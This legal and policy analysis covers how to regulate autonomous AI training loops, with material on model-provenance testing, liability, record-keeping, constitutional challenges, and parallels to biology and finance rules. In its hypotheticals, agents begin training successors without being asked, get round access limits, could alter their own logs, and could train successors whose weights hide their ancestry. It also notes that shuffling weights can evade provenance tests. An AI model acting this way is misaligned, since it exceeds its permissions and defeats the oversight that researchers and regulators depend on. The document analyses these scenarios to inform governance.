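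Someone trying to hide a model's origin could shuffle its hidden units. The model would behave exactly as before, but the simple test would fail. Zhu and colleagues have a second test that withstands shuffling and even the retraining of individual layers from scratch, but it doesn't give an exact p-value. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, describe another score that shuffling does not affect. In their experiments on small models, it separated descendants from unrelated models without error. They point out that such a score shows whether two models share an ancestor, but not which came first. Proving the order takes dates or other records.

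Both papers treat a model as independent if someone trained it from scratch on another model's outputs. An agent could train a successor this way, and the successor's weights would show no link to the model the researcher downloaded.

### Comparing the answers

If a company keeps its weights private, an outsider can only prompt the model. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, send random prompts to the suspect model and its possible parent, and count how often both choose the same next token. They do the same with the suspect and several unrelated "control" models. The null hypothesis is that the suspect agrees with the possible parent no more often than with a control.

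The suspect model has to agree significantly more often with the possible parent than with every control. If it agrees with the Chinese model on 40% of 3,000 prompts and with the closest control on 30%, the difference is about eight standard errors, far too large to be chance.

Nikolić and colleagues tested more than 600 models, none with more than 4 billion parameters. With 3,000 prompts, 90–95% of the parents they identified were correct, and they found the parents of 80–90% of the derived models. Accuracy depended heavily on the choice of controls, and with only four random controls, fewer than 10% of the identifications were correct in the more varied of their two collections. They did not test models whose makers were trying to evade the method.

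A small p-value also proves less here than in a comparison of weights. It rules out chance, but two models may give similar answers because their developers used similar data. *TokenPrint* (2026), which compares the words models tend to produce, found more similarity between independently trained models with identical data (0.48) than between fine-tuned versions of the same base model (0.39). It also tried to identify the base models of five systems fine-tuned on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1. The correct base was always among the top two candidates but came first only once (an average rank of 1.8). Such a result would give an investigator a useful lead but only weak evidence for a conviction.

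A test can avoid this problem by using the order of the training data. Language models tend to memorise later examples slightly better than earlier ones. If the original developer shuffled its data, an unrelated model should not show this pattern. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 40 fine-tuned models for it and reported p-values of roughly 10⁻⁸ or less for all but six. However, the tester needs the training data in its original order, so an American prosecutor would probably need the Chinese company's help.

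### How Cursor's base model came to light

In March 2026 Cursor, an American company that makes an AI coding tool, launched a model called Composer 2 without mentioning that it had built it on Kimi K2.5, a later version of Moonshot's Kimi K2. According to VentureBeat, a developer found out within hours by intercepting the tool's internet traffic and reading a model name that contained "kimi-k2p5-rl". Cursor soon confirmed it, and its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names Kimi K2.5 as the base. Moonshot said Cursor had used the model through an authorised commercial partnership, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026).

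The evidence for Cursor's base model was a careless label. Identifying the model with a statistical test might have been harder, because it had been modified far more heavily than Llemma's and outsiders did not have the weights. Cursor said that only about a quarter of the total compute came from the base model, so its own training used about three times as much compute as the original. When the House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on China later investigated American companies' use of Chinese models, they relied on document requests, briefings and internal evaluation records, including from Cursor's owner, Anysphere.

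Other companies disclose such links themselves. According to Cisco, NVIDIA publicly documents that some of its Nemotron models use weights from Alibaba's Qwen. Cisco's *Models Don't Have Passports* adds that a model's weights, synthetic data and reward signals can come from different countries. A match between two sets of weights therefore proves only part of a model's origin.

### What each kind of rule requires a prosecutor to prove

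Under an origin-based rule, a model's ancestry is part of the offence, so a strong match may decide much of the case. Ancestry may also matter under a developer-based rule, because a regulator needs to know how much computing went into the original model. Suppose a company extended the example's Chinese model in the same proportions as Cursor extended Kimi K2.5. The company's own training would take 8.7 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the EU's threshold for systemic risk, but the total including the original model's training would be about 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is above it. A regulator who did not know about the original model would wrongly place the new one below the threshold.

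Ancestry matters much less under an activity-based rule. Under the invented clause, the prosecutor has to prove that an agent chose the training and that rounds began without approval. The finished weights cannot show this. If the researcher in version A chose by hand the same data, settings and sequence of runs as the agent in version C, the resulting files could be identical. Saved models from earlier rounds would show that the training happened in stages, but not who approved each stage.

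Provenance testing could still help in version D, where someone might publish the loop's result under a false name. If the published file is an exact copy of one on the university's cluster, the two have the same cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file's contents. Any change to the weights changes the hash, but an independence test could still link an altered copy to the university's model. The test would also link the copy to every other model descended from the same Chinese original, so investigators would have to show that the published model was closer to the university's final version than to the others.

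### Whose act was it?

Suppose a doctoral student starts version C's loop while working for a principal investigator, the academic who leads the project. The university owns the cluster, and a software company made the program that turns the downloaded model into an agent.

The student is the most obvious person to have "run" the process. But the cluster's log identifies only an account, and research groups sometimes share accounts, so investigators would need messages or other evidence to show who was using it. The principal investigator could be equally guilty without touching the computer, because criminal law generally treats someone who orders or deliberately assists an offence like the person who commits it. A principal investigator who had approved only "automated tuning" would have a better defence.

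American federal law can hold an organisation criminally liable for what its employees do in the course of their jobs and at least partly for its benefit. The Supreme Court accepted this in a 1909 case about a railway company. A university might argue that a student on a scholarship is not an employee. If the university is public, a court might also have to decide whether "person" in the statute includes part of a state government.

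In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a data protection authority could fine a company for an intentional or negligent breach without first identifying the person responsible. The AI Act also requires intention or negligence for fines on providers of general-purpose models. A European ban on the loop could follow the same approach, so investigators would not always need to trace a breach to one person.

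If the group had rented its chips, the cloud company would have supplied equipment for the loop without running it. A company is normally liable for assisting a crime only if it knew about the crime and intended to help. Its defense would be weaker if it had continued the service after a specific warning from an agency. The maker of the agent software could make much the same defense, unless it had advertised the software as a way to run unlicensed loops.

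Hacker and Holweg examine a related problem, civil liability when a modified model causes harm. They regard the model's output as the joint work of the original developer and the modifier. They recommend keeping a copy of the original model so that a tester can check whether it has the same fault. The comparison could show whether a dangerous behaviour came from the Chinese company or the university, but not which person at the university left the loop running.

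### How the mental element changes the case

The invented clause punishes only people who act "knowingly". This generally means knowing the facts that make the conduct illegal, though not the law itself. In *Flores-Figueroa v. United States* (2009), the Supreme Court said that courts ordinarily apply "knowingly" to every element of the offence listed after it. A prosecutor might therefore have to prove that the student knew the loop had exceeded the computing limit, and a student who had never added up the operations could escape conviction. A legislature could avoid this by specifying that the limit applies whether or not the person knows the total.

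Deliberate ignorance is a poor defence. If the principal investigator strongly suspected an illegal loop and told the student not to send any details, an American court could treat the investigator as having known about it.

A recklessness standard would matter most when an agent begins training unasked. Suppose the student tells the agent to raise a test score, gives it access to all 32 chips and goes home. The agent then starts training its own successors. Under a "knowingly" standard, the student commits an offence only if they find out and leave the loop running. Under a recklessness standard, the student could be guilty from the start if they had seen the risk and ignored it. Warnings in the software's manual, or a similar incident in the same laboratory, could help prove that they had seen it. A student who had forbidden training and limited the agent's access to the chips would have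 a strong defence, even if the agent got round the limits.

Strict liability would make the student's state of mind irrelevant, but the statute would still have to specify who "runs" a process that nobody ordered. It could name the person who started the agent, the owner of the computers, or both. Strict liability is the easiest standard to enforce and the harshest on careful people. In 1975 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a company warehouse because he had the authority to prevent the problem. He was fined $250. Punishment on that basis is easier to justify when it is a small fine than when it is a prison sentence. A sensible statute would reserve prison for people who knew about the loop and fine institutions that failed to control their computers.

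| Possible defendant | "Knowingly" | "Recklessly" | Strict liability | Most useful record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student who set up the loop | Liable | Liable | Liable | Instructions to the agent |
| Student whose agent began unasked | Liable only after finding out | Liable if they ignored a known risk | Liable if the law names whoever started the agent | Agent transcript and login times |
| Principal investigator | Liable if they ordered or deliberately assisted it | Liable if they ignored a known risk in work they directed | Liable only if the law names supervisors | Messages and approvals |
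| University | Usually depends on an employee's guilt | Usually depends on an employee's guilt | Liable if the law names the computers' owner | Employment records and cluster rules |
| Cloud company | Unlikely without specific notice | Unlikely without clear warnings | Liable only if the law names hosts | Warnings it received |
| Maker of the agent software | Unlikely unless it promoted illegal use | Possible if it hid a known tendency to start training | Liable only if the law names makers | Test results and manuals |

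### What would a duty to keep records involve?

Three kinds of record would settle most of these disputes. A run log shows when each training job started and under which account. An approval record shows who agreed to the job and what they had seen. An agent transcript contains the person's instructions, the agent's commands and the results. The transcript would support a student who denies having ordered a loop if it showed that the student told the agent to tune the learning rate and that the agent decided on its own, hours later, to train a successor.

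An agent with access to its own log could alter it, as could a person with something to hide, so the log should be kept on a separate computer where neither can edit it. Thakur and Khoury mention another safeguard, called proof of learning, in which the developer keeps a detailed record of the training. Someone else can then repeat parts of the training and check that they lead to the same weights. This makes a training history harder to fake, but it does not show whether a person approved the run.

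Few organisations keep such records voluntarily. Companies that download models from public libraries rarely record how they alter them, according to Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026). The "AI bill of materials" that the House committees recommend would not show who approved a model's training.

For a small laboratory, the storage cost depends mostly on whether it has to keep every model. A hundred rounds of version C involve about 105 billion tokens of text, or 420 gigabytes at four bytes per token. Storing that in the cloud at $23 per terabyte per month would cost about $10 a month. But if the model is as large as Kimi K2, a full copy takes a terabyte, and keeping one from every round would cost $2,300 a month. Over a year, that would be more than the $18,000 spent on computing. A legislature should therefore require laboratories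 to keep the text and a hash of each model, but let them delete the weights.

The staff time could cost more than storing the text. At 15 minutes for each approval, a hundred rounds would take 25 hours. The researcher in version B, where an agent tunes one approved run, would need only one approval. Hacker and Holweg support simpler compliance for small firms, as long as they remain liable for harm. Simpler record-keeping could mean a free program that creates the log automatically. Universities would be used to such a duty, because federal grant rules already require them to keep project records for three years after the final financial report.

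In the United States, a record-keeping duty should cover lawful automated training as well as illegal loops. In *Marchetti v. United States* (1968), the Supreme Court held that the government could not punish a gambler for failing to register when registering would have meant admitting to a crime. A duty that applied only to people running forbidden loops would be open to the same challenge. Organisations cannot claim the protection against self-incrimination, so the problem would mainly concern individuals working alone.

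A modest fine for careless gaps in the records, with a much heavier penalty for deliberately destroying them, would avoid two problems. If every gap were punished as heavily as running an illegal loop, a student could face prison because a disk had failed. If the penalty were always light, anyone who had run an illegal loop would be better off deleting the log.

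## May a legislature forbid a kind of research, and have such bans worked?

US and EU law both allow legislatures to ban some dangerous experiments, and such bans in biology go back decades. But even a well-enforced ban on autonomous training loops would have to survive a challenge in court. American challengers would mostly rely on the First Amendment's protection of speech and on the rule that criminal statutes must be clear. In the EU, they would rely on the freedom of science.

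### Is running a training loop speech?

The argument that software is speech comes largely from two cases about encryption, the scrambling of messages so that outsiders cannot read them. In the 1990s, American export rules required a licence to publish encryption programs online. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish one called Snuffle, and Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post several on a course website.

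In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, sided with Bernstein two to one. The majority reasoned that people write source code, the text of a program, for other people to read as well as for computers, and that cryptographers use it much as mathematicians use equations. The opinion has no legal force because the full court withdrew it to rehear the case and the government then settled, but other courts have cited it widely, according to Lawfare.

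In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit also held that the First Amendment protects source code. It said that judges should consider what the code can do when weighing the government's reasons for regulating it, and that the government must show the harms are "real, not merely conjectural". The court sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules passed this test.

Bernstein and Junger both wanted to publish something, but the researcher in version C leaves a closed loop running and publishes nothing. An activity-based rule would still let that researcher describe the loop, teach it and post its code. The Supreme Court set the usual test for such rules in a 1968 case about burning draft cards. A law aimed at conduct may restrict some expression if it serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and restricts no more expression than it needs to. A ban on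 unattended training fits that test fairly well. The *Bernstein* panel itself distinguished export licences for code from building permits, which are not censorship merely because a newspaper needs one for its printing plant.

A challenger could reply that experiments produce the information that scientists then communicate. In a 2011 case about the sale of pharmacy records, the Supreme Court said that creating information counts as speech. However, the Court has never recognised a general right to experiment. If it did, many ordinary laws on laboratory animals, radioactive materials and human subjects would need a much stronger justification.

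Banning publication of the resulting model, as in version D, raises a harder question. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, argue that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but not model weights, which nobody reads number by number. They compare weights to object code, the machine-readable form of a program. The comparison is sensible, but it has less legal authority behind it than they suggest. The *Bernstein* panel left object code undecided, because Snuffle was source code, whereas they read the decision as refusing to protect object code. Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) argues instead that the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict the publication and use of open models. No Supreme Court decision settles the matter, so a separate offence of publishing a model from an unlicensed loop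 would be more open to a First Amendment challenge than a ban on running the loop.

### Bans on subjects, and licences

The research ban in MIRI's draft treaty, which could cover even pencil-and-paper mathematics, would be the most vulnerable to a constitutional challenge. Stopping someone from publishing a better training method would be a classic prior restraint, which courts presume is unconstitutional. The government would have to prove that publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. It failed to prove this in 1971, when it tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War.

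The government obtained a prior restraint in 1979, when a district judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material. Mark and Scher point out that the judge had evidence of what such bombs do, whereas no clear precedent allows a prior restraint for a speculative risk, even an existential one. The containment failures of 2026 would give the government more evidence than it had when Mark and Scher wrote, but it would still have to connect a particular paper to a specific and nearly immediate disaster.

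A licensing requirement is easier to defend than a ban on publication. Mark and Scher expect that a court that thought a licensing scheme restricted speech would look for clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a court and a burden on the government to justify each refusal. The encryption rules in *Bernstein* lacked these safeguards. Officials had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the President, who had no deadline, and an applicant who lost could not go to court.

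The pause in S. 5493, the Senate's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, has a similar weakness because it would last until a new department wrote its rules. A quick licence for automated training would therefore be legally safer and better for honest researchers. The agency could still suspend a licence before holding a hearing if the danger were imminent, since courts have allowed officials to seize diseased food without a prior hearing for the same reason.

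Congress would also have to give the agency this power expressly. Under the major questions doctrine, courts require clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides matters of great economic or political importance, and Mark and Scher find that no existing agency has that authorisation for AI research. Congress could let the agency update the definition of a loop, within limits. In 1991, the Supreme Court upheld a similar delegation, which let the Attorney General temporarily add new drugs to the list of illegal ones.

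### When is a criminal statute too vague?

An American court can strike down a criminal statute as "void for vagueness" if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, or if it leaves that decision to police and prosecutors. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court applied this rule to a law that gave longer sentences to people with earlier convictions for crimes involving a "serious potential risk" of injury. Judges had to imagine the ordinary version of each crime and guess how risky it was. The Court added that juries can usually judge the risk of what a defendant actually did.

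That distinction favours activity-based rules, because whether a person approved a round of training is a question about a past event. Deciding whether a model has a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence, in the words of S. 5493, requires speculation about the future. The bill's list of six traits helps, because a prosecutor could point to one of them, but terms such as "greatly accelerate" remain unclear. Requiring knowledge or recklessness makes a vague law less unfair but does not cure the vagueness, since a person can know every fact about a model and still not know whether the law covers it.

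The invented clause is much clearer than that, though it should define "approval". The broad wording, which covers any automated process that repeatedly "improves an AI system", would leave a researcher unsure whether faster answers or fewer refusals count as improvements. Courts also tolerate more vagueness in civil rules than in criminal ones, which is another reason to enforce any provision against avoidance with civil fines.

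Developer-based laws are rarely vague about whom they bind, because they use numerical thresholds. They are more vulnerable to challenges over what they require companies to disclose. California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish information about their training data, and xAI sued, arguing that the state was compelling it to speak. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, a judge refused to suspend the law in March 2026 but warned that xAI might still win, and the case is on appeal. Lawfare explains that a disclosure requirement's chance of surviving can depend heavily on whether a judge treats it as commercial speech and which standard the judge then applies. SB 53's requirements for safety frameworks and transparency reports could face the same challenge.

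An origin-based import ban would raise questions about the right to receive information from abroad. The Supreme Court upheld that right in 1965 for people who received communist publications by post. But in January 2025 it upheld a law banning TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, mainly because of the data the app collects. That decision would lend less support to a ban on downloaded weights, because a model running on a university's own computers need not send data to anyone.

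| Rule | Main American challenge | Drafting that would lower the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Developer-based disclosure duties | Compelled speech | Ask for facts, and let companies send sensitive judgements to the regulator in confidence |
| Activity-based ban on the loop | Vague terms; the claim that experiments are speech | Define approval, and leave discussion and publication free |
| Capability-based ban on possession | Vagueness | Limit the offence to models on a published list, with time to delete them |
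| Origin-based ban on imports | The right to receive foreign information | Rely on evidence of a specific security risk |
| Ban on publishing weights | Prior restraint | Use a licence with a deadline and access to a court |
| Ban on a subject of research | Prior restraint | Forbid particular experiments instead |

### Freedom of science in Europe

Under Article 13 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, "scientific research shall be free of constraint". The Charter binds the EU's institutions, and member states when they apply EU law. Article 52 allows limits on this freedom if they are set out in law, respect the essence of the right, and are necessary and proportionate to a genuine public aim. The Charter itself also limits research, since Article 3 prohibits the reproductive cloning of human beings.

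Proportionality requires a measure to be suitable for its aim, to go no further than necessary, and to impose no burden that outweighs its benefit. The EU's courts also expect a legislature to pursue its aim consistently. A ban on a university's small autonomous training loop would be hard to defend if large companies could run much bigger ones freely, so an EU rule that applied to everyone would also need strict duties for the largest developers.

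The necessity test would be the main obstacle to a ban on possession. Such a ban would make it illegal to fine-tune a capable model by hand (version A), whereas a ban on the loop would restrict research much less. The legislature would have to show that the narrower ban would not work, perhaps because officials could not detect a loop in time. That argument is serious because version C leaves so little evidence, but it would be stronger if the legislature had first tried licences and compulsory records.

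European judges generally accept precautions before scientists are certain of a danger. In a 2002 case about antibiotics in animal feed, the EU's General Court upheld a ban on that basis, but held that a purely hypothetical risk is not enough. Article 49 of the Charter requires that criminal offences have a basis in law and that penalties not be disproportionate to the offence, so 20 years in prison for an unlicensed fine-tuning project would be difficult to justify.

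National legislatures also have some freedom to forbid research. In 2015 the European Court of Human Rights, which applies a separate treaty, upheld an Italian law that prevented a woman from donating her frozen embryos to research. The court gave Italy wide discretion because European countries disagreed about the ethics. A government might get less discretion over AI training, where the dispute is mostly about how large the risk is.

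### Embryo research in Britain

Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 is the closest existing model for an activity-based licensing rule. It forbids anyone to create, keep or use a human embryo outside the body without a licence, with a few narrow exceptions. The rule applies to professors, private clinics and amateurs, whoever funds the work. A regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, inspects the premises and grants research licences only for listed purposes.

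The Act also forbids some activities that no licence can permit. The best known is keeping an embryo after the primitive streak, an early sign of the body's axis, appears or for more than 14 days, whichever comes first. Breaking that limit carries up to ten years in prison, compared with up to two for working without a licence. The 14-day limit replaces a contested moral judgement about when an embryo deserves protection with a rule that anyone can apply by counting days.

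The original Act defined an embryo as one "where fertilisation is complete". After scientists cloned Dolly the sheep, lawyers noticed that cloning involves no fertilisation. In November 2001 the High Court accepted that the Act did not cover cloned human embryos, and Parliament passed an emergency law against reproductive cloning within weeks. Higher courts later reversed the decision by relying on the Act's purpose, and Parliament rewrote the definition in 2008. The Act still does not clearly cover the embryo-like structures that scientists now grow from stem cells, so British researchers published a voluntary code in 2024. A legal definition of a training loop would probably become outdated faster than this one did.

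Few prosecutions have followed, and none of the well-known ones concerned embryo research. In 2010 two men received suspended sentences for running a website that supplied sperm without a licence. They had advertised the service openly, and a customer complained. In 2003 an embryologist went to prison for pretending to implant embryos, but the offences were assault and false accounting, which were already crimes. The regulator has also made mistakes. In 2007 it searched two London clinics on suspicion of unlicensed treatment, and a court later quashed the warrants.

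This record suggests that scientists obey the Act, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. For the Act's first 26 years, nobody could keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for close to 14 days, so the time limit did not restrict researchers. In 2016 teams in Britain and the United States reached 12 or 13 days and stopped, which is better evidence because both teams had a scientific reason to continue. The regulator proposed in 2024 that Parliament extend the limit to 28 days. A ban on training loops would restrict people from the start, because researchers can already run small loops and companies stand to profit from large ones.

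### Biological weapons and peaceful purposes

The main American statute on biological weapons, 18 U.S.C. § 175, depends on purpose. It forbids knowingly developing, producing, acquiring or possessing a biological agent or toxin for use as a weapon, with a maximum penalty of life in prison. Since 2001 it has also been a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to possess an agent of a type or in a quantity that is not reasonably justified by a protective, "bona fide research" or other peaceful purpose. The prosecutor does not have to prove any plan to attack. Separate rules require laboratories to register the most dangerous agents and the people who handle them.

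Many of the clearest prosecutions began with an attack or a threat. A Texas woman was sentenced to 18 years in prison for mailing letters containing the poison ricin to President Obama and others in 2013. Cases against scientists have been less clear-cut. In 2003 Thomas Butler, a plague researcher in Texas, told his university that 30 vials of plague bacteria were missing. A jury acquitted him of smuggling plague into the country and lying to the FBI, but convicted him of fraud over research contracts and of improperly exporting samples to Tanzania.

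The case of Steven Kurtz, an artist in Buffalo, is a warning for AI legislation. In 2004 Kurtz called for help because his wife had died in her sleep, and emergency workers noticed laboratory equipment and bacteria in the house. The bacteria were harmless and meant for art exhibitions. Federal agents investigated him under the biological weapons statute, but a grand jury indicted him only for mail and wire fraud over how he had obtained the samples, and a judge dismissed the case in 2008. The statute's exception for peaceful purposes may have protected Kurtz from a weapons charge, but he still spent four years as a suspect. A safety exemption in a ban on training loops could leave researchers in a similar position, because officials would have to investigate before they could tell whether it applied.

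The statute also did not prevent the worst attack, in 2001, when someone mailed anthrax to politicians and journalists and killed five people. Investigators eventually used genetic mutations in the spores to link them to a flask at an Army laboratory, and suspected Bruce Ivins, a researcher there who had lawful access to it. Ivins died in 2008 before prosecutors could bring charges. A National Research Council committee concluded in 2011 that the science alone could not prove where the spores came from. The genetic match narrowed the search but could not identify the person responsible, and evidence of a model's ancestry has the same limit.

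Another failure came in 2018, when a federal judge dismissed a charge of possessing ricin because the statute referred to an outdated list in government regulations. Congress corrected the reference in 2019. A legislature that let a regulator list forbidden AI models would also need to keep its statute's reference to the list current, and the list would need updating far more often than a list of toxins.

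### Gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research gives a virus or other organism new or stronger properties, such as the ability to spread more easily. Scientists do it to learn which natural strains might cause a pandemic, but critics fear that an altered strain could escape. The US government has mostly controlled this research by deciding what to fund. It paused funding for certain influenza and coronavirus experiments in 2014, replaced the pause with case-by-case review in 2017, and tightened the review in 2024. President Trump ordered a stop to dangerous projects in May 2025.

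The current rules, set out in the United States Government's *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026), forbid federal funding for work with a biological agent that is meant to produce, produces or has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, and that could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making the agent more harmful, helping it to spread, changing which species it infects and recreating an extinct one. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) describes the policy as the first explicit prohibition on this research. An independent federal board must review projects that might produce such an outcome. Violators can lose their funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

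The policy mixes the approaches in this debate, because it describes an activity but binds those who take federal money. Institutions that receive federal funding for life sciences must check all their research in the field, including privately funded projects, and report dangerous projects each year. A laboratory with no federal funding is only "strongly encouraged" to do the same. According to the policy's first footnote, stopping the research at every American organisation would take a new statute. An interagency working group is to consider options for privately funded work.

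Oversight tied to research funding can miss private laboratories. In December 2022, a local official in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose running through the wall of a supposedly empty warehouse. The building housed a private laboratory with mice and containers labelled with the names of dangerous pathogens. Prosecutors charged the operator over medical tests, not the pathogens. Nobody showed that the laboratory was doing gain-of-function research, but no funding agency would have known if it had been.

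Funding rules also cause disputes about who paid for what. In October 2022 researchers at Boston University posted a paper about a hybrid coronavirus they had made. Federal officials asked why they had not heard about it earlier, and the university answered that federal grants had paid only for tools and methods. The EcoHealth Alliance, a nonprofit that passed federal money to a laboratory in Wuhan, reported nearly two years late that mice infected with an altered coronavirus became sicker than those infected with the original. It denied breaking its reporting duties, but in January 2025 the government barred it from federal funding for five years. In both cases the information came from the researchers' own documents, and the government's main means of enforcement was its control over funding.

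The 2026 policy will rely on similar disclosures. Lead researchers must state in writing whether a proposal falls within the definition, and the review board may audit up to a quarter of the negative answers each year. If an experiment unexpectedly turns out to be forbidden, the researcher must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. A similar duty would be useful where AI agents start training successors unasked, because it applies even if nobody planned the result, and a person can comply by stopping and reporting.

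Scientists object mainly to the definition. The ASM, a microbiologists' association, warned that the broad categories would weaken the response to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu, quotes the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long favoured stricter controls and thinks the policy could prove either too loose or too strict in practice. The article also reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 remain on hold, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The earlier policies relied partly on lists of agents. The new one replaces those lists with a judgement about risk, which closes loopholes but is harder for researchers to predict.

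### How far does the comparison extend to training loops?

The British Act shows that a legislature can bind everyone and still allow much research if it combines a licence with a few firm limits. It is also some evidence that universities would obey a ban they could easily evade. In all three fields, customers, colleagues, published work or accidents revealed most breaches. An agency enforcing a ban on loops would depend on the same sources but have fewer physical clues.

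Embryo researchers need donated eggs or embryos, which generally come from licensed clinics, and biologists need samples or synthetic DNA. Governments can therefore check research where these materials are supplied. Under a policy that the White House issued on 5 November 2026, federally funded scientists must buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers that screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA. Laboratory DNA printers will have to refuse jobs that an approved screener has not authorised. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, notes in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that the policy does not cover private buyers, and urges Congress to cover all suppliers through two pending bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197.

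Chips are the nearest equivalent in AI, and a cloud company could screen its customers in a similar way. But a DNA supplier can compare the ordered sequence to known dangers, whereas an order for chips does not show how the customer will use them. Model weights are even harder to control, because someone can copy them without using up any material or removing the original.

Another difference is that few people can culture a human embryo for two weeks, and most of them know one another's work. They need clinics, ethics committees and journals, any of which can refuse to cooperate. By contrast, someone running a small training loop needs a downloaded model and some rented or borrowed hardware, and an agent can supply much of the skill.

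An inspector can also recognise a forbidden object more easily in biology than in AI. An embryo 15 days old is illegal in Britain whoever made it and for whatever reason, but a trained model looks the same whether a person or an agent chose its training. Biological weapons pose a similar problem, because the same vial of bacteria may be meant for a vaccine project or a plot. The biological weapons statute therefore lets a jury consider type, quantity and circumstances together. A legislature could similarly let a jury infer an autonomous training loop from missing approvals, the number of runs and the instructions to the agent.

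The 2026 gain-of-function policy does not prohibit purely computational research, even the design of new biological agents, unless the project involves a foreign organisation or person of concern. Its restrictions otherwise begin when someone proposes to make the agent in a laboratory. Version C has no such later stage, because the loop produces a working model on the computer where it runs.

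## Can the two approaches be combined?

A statute can put duties on the largest developers and also restrict training loops, whoever runs them. Financial regulators have long used both kinds of rule together, and economists have worked out in some detail when each is better.

### Same activity, same regulation?

In finance, the counterpart of a developer-based rule is an entity-based rule. In *Entity-based vs activity-based regulation*, Borio, Claessens and Tarashev (2022) of the Bank for International Settlements classify rules by what they constrain. An activity-based rule limits one activity by itself. For example, a cap on a mortgage relative to the house's value applies regardless of the lender's other business. An entity-based rule limits a combination of activities within one firm. A bank's minimum capital, for instance, depends on both how it raises money and how riskily it lends.

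As technology companies moved into payments and lending, banks took up the slogan "same activity, same risk, same regulation". *Regulating fintech* (Restoy, 2021), a speech by the chairman of the BIS's Financial Stability Institute, says the industry proposed the idea first. Banks complained that their payment subsidiaries had to follow rules that their new rivals did not. Regulators liked the idea as a way to stop companies outside their reach from doing regulated business. *Implementing the principle of "same activity, same risk, same regulation"* (BBVA Research, 2021), from the research arm of a Spanish bank, calls the principle key to fair competition. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, later based its *Global regulatory framework for crypto-asset activities* (2023) on the same principle.

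Restoy replies that the same activity can carry different risks in different firms. Suppose a bank and a finance company make identical loans, the bank with its depositors' money and the finance company with its owners'. If the loans go bad, the finance company's owners lose their investment, but the bank's depositors may rush to withdraw their savings, and the panic may spread to other banks. An inspector who looked only at the loans would miss this difference. Restoy therefore prefers entity-based rules for financial stability and competition, and activity-based rules for protecting consumers and preventing money laundering, where he sees no reason to treat providers differently.

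BIS authors have reached different conclusions. Restoy wants more entity-based rules for large technology companies. In *Regulating big techs in finance*, Carstens, Claessens and colleagues (2021) describe the existing system as activity-based, because firms need a licence for each line of business, and think entity-based rules could be added. Another BIS paper calls activity-based regulation a good starting point, according to Central Banking's *Global big tech regulation needed, says BIS paper*. Borio and colleagues think neither kind is better in general. They favour activity-based rules when an activity can cause a crisis even if the firms performing it are sound, and when regulators can control it without looking at the rest of the firm. They also recommend using both kinds together in a "belt-and-braces" approach, such as mortgage caps alongside capital requirements.

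The U.S. Financial Stability Oversight Council can place a large financial company that is not a bank under the Federal Reserve's supervision. In 2026 it proposed to deal with risky activities first and single out a company only if that failed, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Issues Proposed Guidance on Nonbank Financial Company Designations*. The law firm Debevoise's *Back to the Future* (2026) explains that the council's 2023 guidance had treated the activity-based approach as one tool among several. In July the council was still working on the final version of the new guidance, according to a U.S. Treasury meeting summary (2026). Its plan relies on regulators who already oversee the activities in question, and no American agency has comparable authority over AI research.

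Under Borio and colleagues' test, the law should regulate the whole company if autonomous training loops are dangerous mainly at the largest developers. It should regulate the loop itself if a loop running on a university's cluster can be dangerous on its own. Nobody yet knows which is true, so there is a reason to consider using both approaches.

The comparison with finance is weaker for open-weight models. Ball and Ramakrishnan take banking as a model for AI because a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight, whereas a drug usually stays as safe as it was when it left the factory. A chatbot that a company runs itself resembles the bank's product. But once the researcher has downloaded the Chinese model, the Chinese company can no longer make that copy safer or more dangerous, while the researcher can change it at will.

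### A ban for large developers only

A legislature could prohibit only large frontier developers from running an autonomous successor-training loop. Version C, the university's closed loop on a downloaded model, would then be legal. This would be the easiest mixed design to enforce, because the agency would already know whom to inspect. The agency would have to prove that the company met the compute and revenue tests and that rounds of training began without human approval.

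The ban might move the work elsewhere. Borio and colleagues note that mortgage caps often apply only to banks, which lets other lenders take the business. A large developer could likewise pay a start-up to run the loop, so the ban should also cover paying others to run one. It would still not cover an independent start-up. At the chip price used earlier, $50 million buys about 2,800 times as much computing as version C's hundred rounds use, and a start-up with no revenue could spend all of that money on a loop.

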